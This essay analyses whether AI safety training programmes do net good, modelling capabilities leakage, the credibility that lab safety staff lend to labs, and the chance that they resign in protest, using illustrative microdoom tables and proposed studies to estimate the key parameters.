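For each year over a 60-year period, the Center for AI Safety's model multiplies a student's hours of research by their ability, the relevance of the topic, their productivity and the chance that they still work in AI. It discounts later research by 20% a year and subtracts what the student would have done without the programme. The model's estimate is 340 quality-adjusted research years per million dollars for an undergraduate stipend scheme, 140 for a university student group and 19 for a summer course. The estimate for paying a talented scientist directly to do safety research is 170, so a programme can do some good and still be a worse use of money than funding a scientist.

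The model includes neither of the indirect costs. It assigns zero value both to research with little relevance to safety and to the work of anyone who leaves AI, so a student who joined a pretraining team would count the same as one who left the field.

The model could easily include leakage. In its simplest example, ten undergraduates each have a 2% chance of becoming a safety researcher for 58 years, which gives 11.6 research years. Suppose each also has a 0.25% chance of becoming a capabilities researcher for as long, which keeps the leakage ratio at 8 to 1. If a year of capabilities work cancels a tenth of a year of safety work, the total falls only slightly, to 11.5. If it cancels ten years of safety work, the total falls to −2.9.

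80,000 Hours makes a simpler estimate for BlueDot Impact. Nearly 1,000 people who have taken its courses now work full-time on AI safety. If the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to do so, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. This estimate accounts for people who would have entered the field anyway, but it leaves out alumni who work on capabilities. If BlueDot had the same ratio of capabilities to safety alumni that MATS reports, about 125 of its alumni would work on capabilities, and the same 10% effect would make BlueDot responsible for 12 or 13 of those careers.

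A first-year university student published *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* in 2026 with a calculator that assumes each doubling of cumulative safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5% of its current level. On that assumption, one early-career researcher does as much good as someone who gives $5.1 million a year to the charity evaluator GiveWell. The student later admitted entering a forecasting group's estimate of the risk as 0.75% when it was 25%, and now endorses the result only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

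One commenter thought the biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does net harm, for example by making AI easier to sell. The student suggested accounting for this by assuming that safety work has a 90% chance of lowering the risk and a 10% chance of raising it by the same amount, which would cut the expected benefit by only a fifth. The commenter was unimpressed and thought nobody should start a safety career without a theory of why past safety work did harm and how to avoid repeating it.

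A tool from the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk, and allows for the chance that a project backfires. According to a commenter who quoted its default settings, a small AI project has a 96.4% chance of doing nothing. If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good, and a bad effect is 30% as large as a good one. On those settings, the expected harm cancels about 13% of the expected good. But the commenter reported that nearly all the results became negative under weightings that put more emphasis on avoiding bad outcomes. As the commenter describes it, the tool uses a single figure for every kind of backfire, so a funder can't use it to judge whether leakage or legitimacy is the greater concern.

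### Credibility that staff can lend or withdraw

A safety researcher's resignation can alarm legislators only if they take the researcher seriously. If they do, the researcher's presence at the lab probably reassured them beforehand. So the more a funder expects resignations to influence legislators, the more legitimacy it should expect safety staff to give the lab while they work there.

Suppose a lab does something that ought to cost it the support of its safety staff, such as releasing a model it knows to be dangerous. Let *K* be the staff's credibility with outsiders and *p* the chance that they publicly withdraw their support. For each unit of credibility, a public withdrawal does *w* units of good, while silence does *l* units of harm because outsiders keep trusting the lab. The expected effect is:

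*K* × [*pw* − (1 − *p*)*l*]

This is positive when *p* is greater than *l* ÷ (*w* + *l*). Credibility increases the size of the effect but doesn't change its sign, so a famous researcher does more good than an unknown one if *p* is above that threshold and more harm if *p* is below it.

Suppose a lab safety worker who stays silent adds 8 microdooms through misplaced trust, and one who speaks up averts 12.

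| Chance that staff withdraw support (*p*) | Microdooms averted per lab safety worker |
|---|---|
| 0% | −8 |
| 20% | −4 |
| 40% | 0 |
| 60% | +4 |
| 100% | +12 |

If half of the harm from misplaced trust has already happened by the time staff speak up, *p* has to exceed 50% instead of 40%. If a growing field makes people who resign so easy to replace that a withdrawal does only half as much good, the threshold rises from 40% to 57%.

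Ellen, who opposes safety research at labs, agrees that a lot depends on *p*. In a discussion under *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a critic pointed out that only employees can blow the whistle. Ellen replied, "This is the crux for me." If some staff exposed dangerous practices, he would have some hope that having safety researchers at the labs was good on balance.

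Some have spoken up. TIME reports that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly if it created AGI. One forum writer counted about six people who criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Estimating *p* would also require knowing how many colleagues shared their concerns but said nothing.

There are reasons to expect a low figure. In the comments on *What if AI safety employees unionised*, one reader struggled to imagine a large fraction of lab employees giving up their unvested shares. Another pointed out that people who resign lose all their bargaining power with the company. Carlsmith, who negotiated unusual freedom to write when he joined Anthropic, doesn't consider it his duty to speak out every time he disagrees with the company. That is sensible, since people would soon ignore someone who complained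 about everything, but it means outsiders can't take his silence for approval.

Funders could try to raise *p* by paying for whistleblowers' lawyers or guaranteeing an income to people who resign. Staff can help by saying in advance what would make them leave. If outsiders know that a researcher would resign over a particular broken promise, her staying is evidence that the lab has kept it, so more of the trust she brings to the company is deserved. If staff stay silent whatever happens, outsiders may eventually stop finding their presence reassuring, which would also reduce the harm from their silence.

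### One hundred entrants under three sets of assumptions

Suppose a programme trains 100 people. Of these, 30 join lab safety teams, 40 join independent organisations, 10 join government bodies, 10 go into capabilities work and 10 leave AI. This gives a leakage ratio of 8 to 1, as reported for MATS. All the numbers are illustrative, including the job destinations. The figures are microdooms averted compared with having no programme, so a negative figure means the risk has increased.

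| | Favourable | Middling | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work of 30 people on lab safety teams | 300 (10 each) | 60 (2 each) | 0 |
| Work of 40 people at independent organisations | 400 (10 each) | 120 (3 each) | 80 (2 each) |
| Work of 10 people in government | 150 (15 each) | 50 (5 each) | 40 (4 each) |
| Harm from 10 people in capabilities | −10 (−1 each) | −50 (−5 each) | −100 (−10 each) |
| Credibility of the 30 lab staff | +120 (*p* = 60%) | −120 (*p* = 20%) | −210 (*p* = 5%) |
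| Total | +960 | +60 | −190 |

In the favourable column, a researcher is worth 10 microdooms, in line with the straight-line estimate. People in government do the most good per person in all three columns, because few of their colleagues can check a lab's technical claims. In the middling column, a lab hire's work is worth less than an independent researcher's because labs have plenty of applicants, and someone similar would probably have taken the job. The hostile column is based on Ellen's view that safety research at labs achieves nothing.

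Under the favourable assumptions, no believable change to any single row makes the total negative. If lab staff never spoke up, the total would still be +600. Each leaver would have to do 97 times as much harm as the table assumes to cancel the benefit. But the table has no row for a trainee who founds a frontier lab. One founder who raised the chance of catastrophe by 960 microdooms, a little under a tenth of a percentage point, would cancel the gain.

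In the middling column, whether the programme does net good or net harm depends on *p*, the chance that staff withdraw their support. If *p* is 10% instead of 20%, the good and harm cancel exactly, and below 10% the programme does net harm. It would also do net harm if each leaver did more than 11 microdooms of harm instead of 5.

In the hostile column, the total would be −90 even if nobody went into capabilities work, so leakage is not the main problem. For the programme to do more good than harm, *p* would have to rise from 5% to about 37%, or the 30 people at labs would have to work somewhere else.

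A funder who thought all three columns equally likely would expect a gain of about 277 microdooms, nearly all of it from the favourable column. If only the favourable and hostile columns were possible, a 17% chance of the favourable one would be enough to make the expected total positive. Many funders reason this way about speculative projects, but it makes the result depend mostly on the most optimistic guesses. A funder more concerned with avoiding harm could reasonably refuse to fund the programme given the same numbers.

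### Sorting programmes by where they send people

Oliver Habryka avoids most of this arithmetic by asking whether a programme's graduates will be rewarded for building more powerful AI or for helping others understand it accurately. He thinks the biggest problem with field-building is that some of it undermines what other field-building has achieved, and a total for the whole field would not show this.

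Habryka offers this as his best short test, not as a full account of how he judges programmes. He is confident about which types of programme do good and which do harm, but he expects many individual organisations to be exceptions.

Habryka's test has no clear result in the example above because, much like the leakage ratio, it depends on how jobs are classified. Forty people work at frontier labs or in other capabilities jobs, and 50 work for independent organisations or governments. If ten of the 50 work for evaluators that need the labs' permission to test models, a sceptic might count those ten in the first group, which would reverse the balance.

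The ratio approach is too lenient. Dividing the good done by people who stay in safety work by the harm done by those who leave gives 85 in the favourable column, 4.6 in the middling one and 1.2 in the hostile one. All three ratios are above 1, so the programme passes even when its total effect is −190. The ratio leaves out the credibility that people who stay in safety jobs at labs give those labs, which is the largest harm in both the middling and hostile columns.

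Habryka's test is more useful for deciding how to change a programme. Suppose the funder sends the 30 people bound for labs to independent organisations instead, where they do as much good as the people already there and add no legitimacy to the labs.

| Assumptions | 30 people at labs | Same 30 at independent organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | +960 | +840 |
| Middling | +60 | +210 |
| Hostile | −190 | +80 |

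The change reduces the net benefit by 120 microdooms in the favourable case, but increases it by 150 in the middling case and 270 in the hostile one. A funder who thought the middling and hostile cases equally likely would have to be more than 64% confident in the favourable one to prefer sending people to labs. In the middling case, the 30 people would do more good by doing nothing than by joining labs, because each lab hire does 2 microdooms of good through work and 4 of harm through misplaced trust.

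These gains require 30 useful jobs outside the labs, and the independent organisations may not have the money or managers for them. Incentives are also only a rough guide to behaviour. Evan Hubinger, while working at Anthropic, publicly admitted that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence. A campaigner at a non-profit may have more reason to alarm donors than to be accurate. The test works best for deciding which programmes need a closer look, particularly those that send most of their graduates to labs and whose organisers can't say how likely these people are to speak up.

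### Which data would change the answer

Replacing the middling column's assumptions one at a time with those from the other columns shows which matter most. The total ranges from −50 to +680 when the value of safety work changes, from −30 to +300 when *p* changes, and from +10 to +100 when the harm each leaver does changes. The value of safety work therefore matters most, but no affordable study could measure it in microdooms. The effect of safety staff on trust is the next largest uncertainty and would be much easier to study.

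One experiment could measure both the cost and the benefit. A researcher could tell one group of legislative staff nothing about a lab's safety team, tell a second group about the team, and tell a third that the team's leader had just resigned in protest, then ask all three about a particular bill to regulate the lab. Suppose mentioning the team lowered support for the bill by four percentage points, and the resignation raised it to six points above the first group's level. The threshold for *p* would then be 4 ÷ (4 + 6), or 40%. Because the units cancel, nobody would have to convert support for a bill into a chance of catastrophe.

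Estimating *p* itself would take a record of each time a lab broke a safety commitment and how many of its safety staff objected in public. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause would be an obvious case. The compilers should decide which cases count before they look at who objected, or they will tend to remember the ones that produced a famous resignation. There would be few cases, but even ten would be better than the anecdotes available now.

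Full tracking of alumni would help mainly by showing how many work at labs and on which teams. If 50 of the 100 trainees in the middling column worked on lab safety teams and only 20 at independent organisations, the total would fall from +60 to −40 even if no more people went into capabilities. Programmes would have to ask alumni which team they are on and follow up with those who don't answer.

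MATS is hiring an analyst to build such records, who will have random samples of informed evaluators check the results. The salary is $140,000 to $185,000, while MATS directs tens of millions of dollars a year towards safety research. If better records improved the use of that money by 1%, the gain would roughly cover the analyst's salary.

Tracking alone can't show what participants would have done without the programme. To find out, a programme could hold a lottery among applicants who only just qualify, then follow both the winners and the losers. This would show how many people the training moves into safety and into or out of capabilities. But if 10% of the winners and 5% of the losers went into capabilities work, a study would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No single MATS cohort is that large, and few of its places could go into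 a lottery, so several programmes would have to run a joint lottery.
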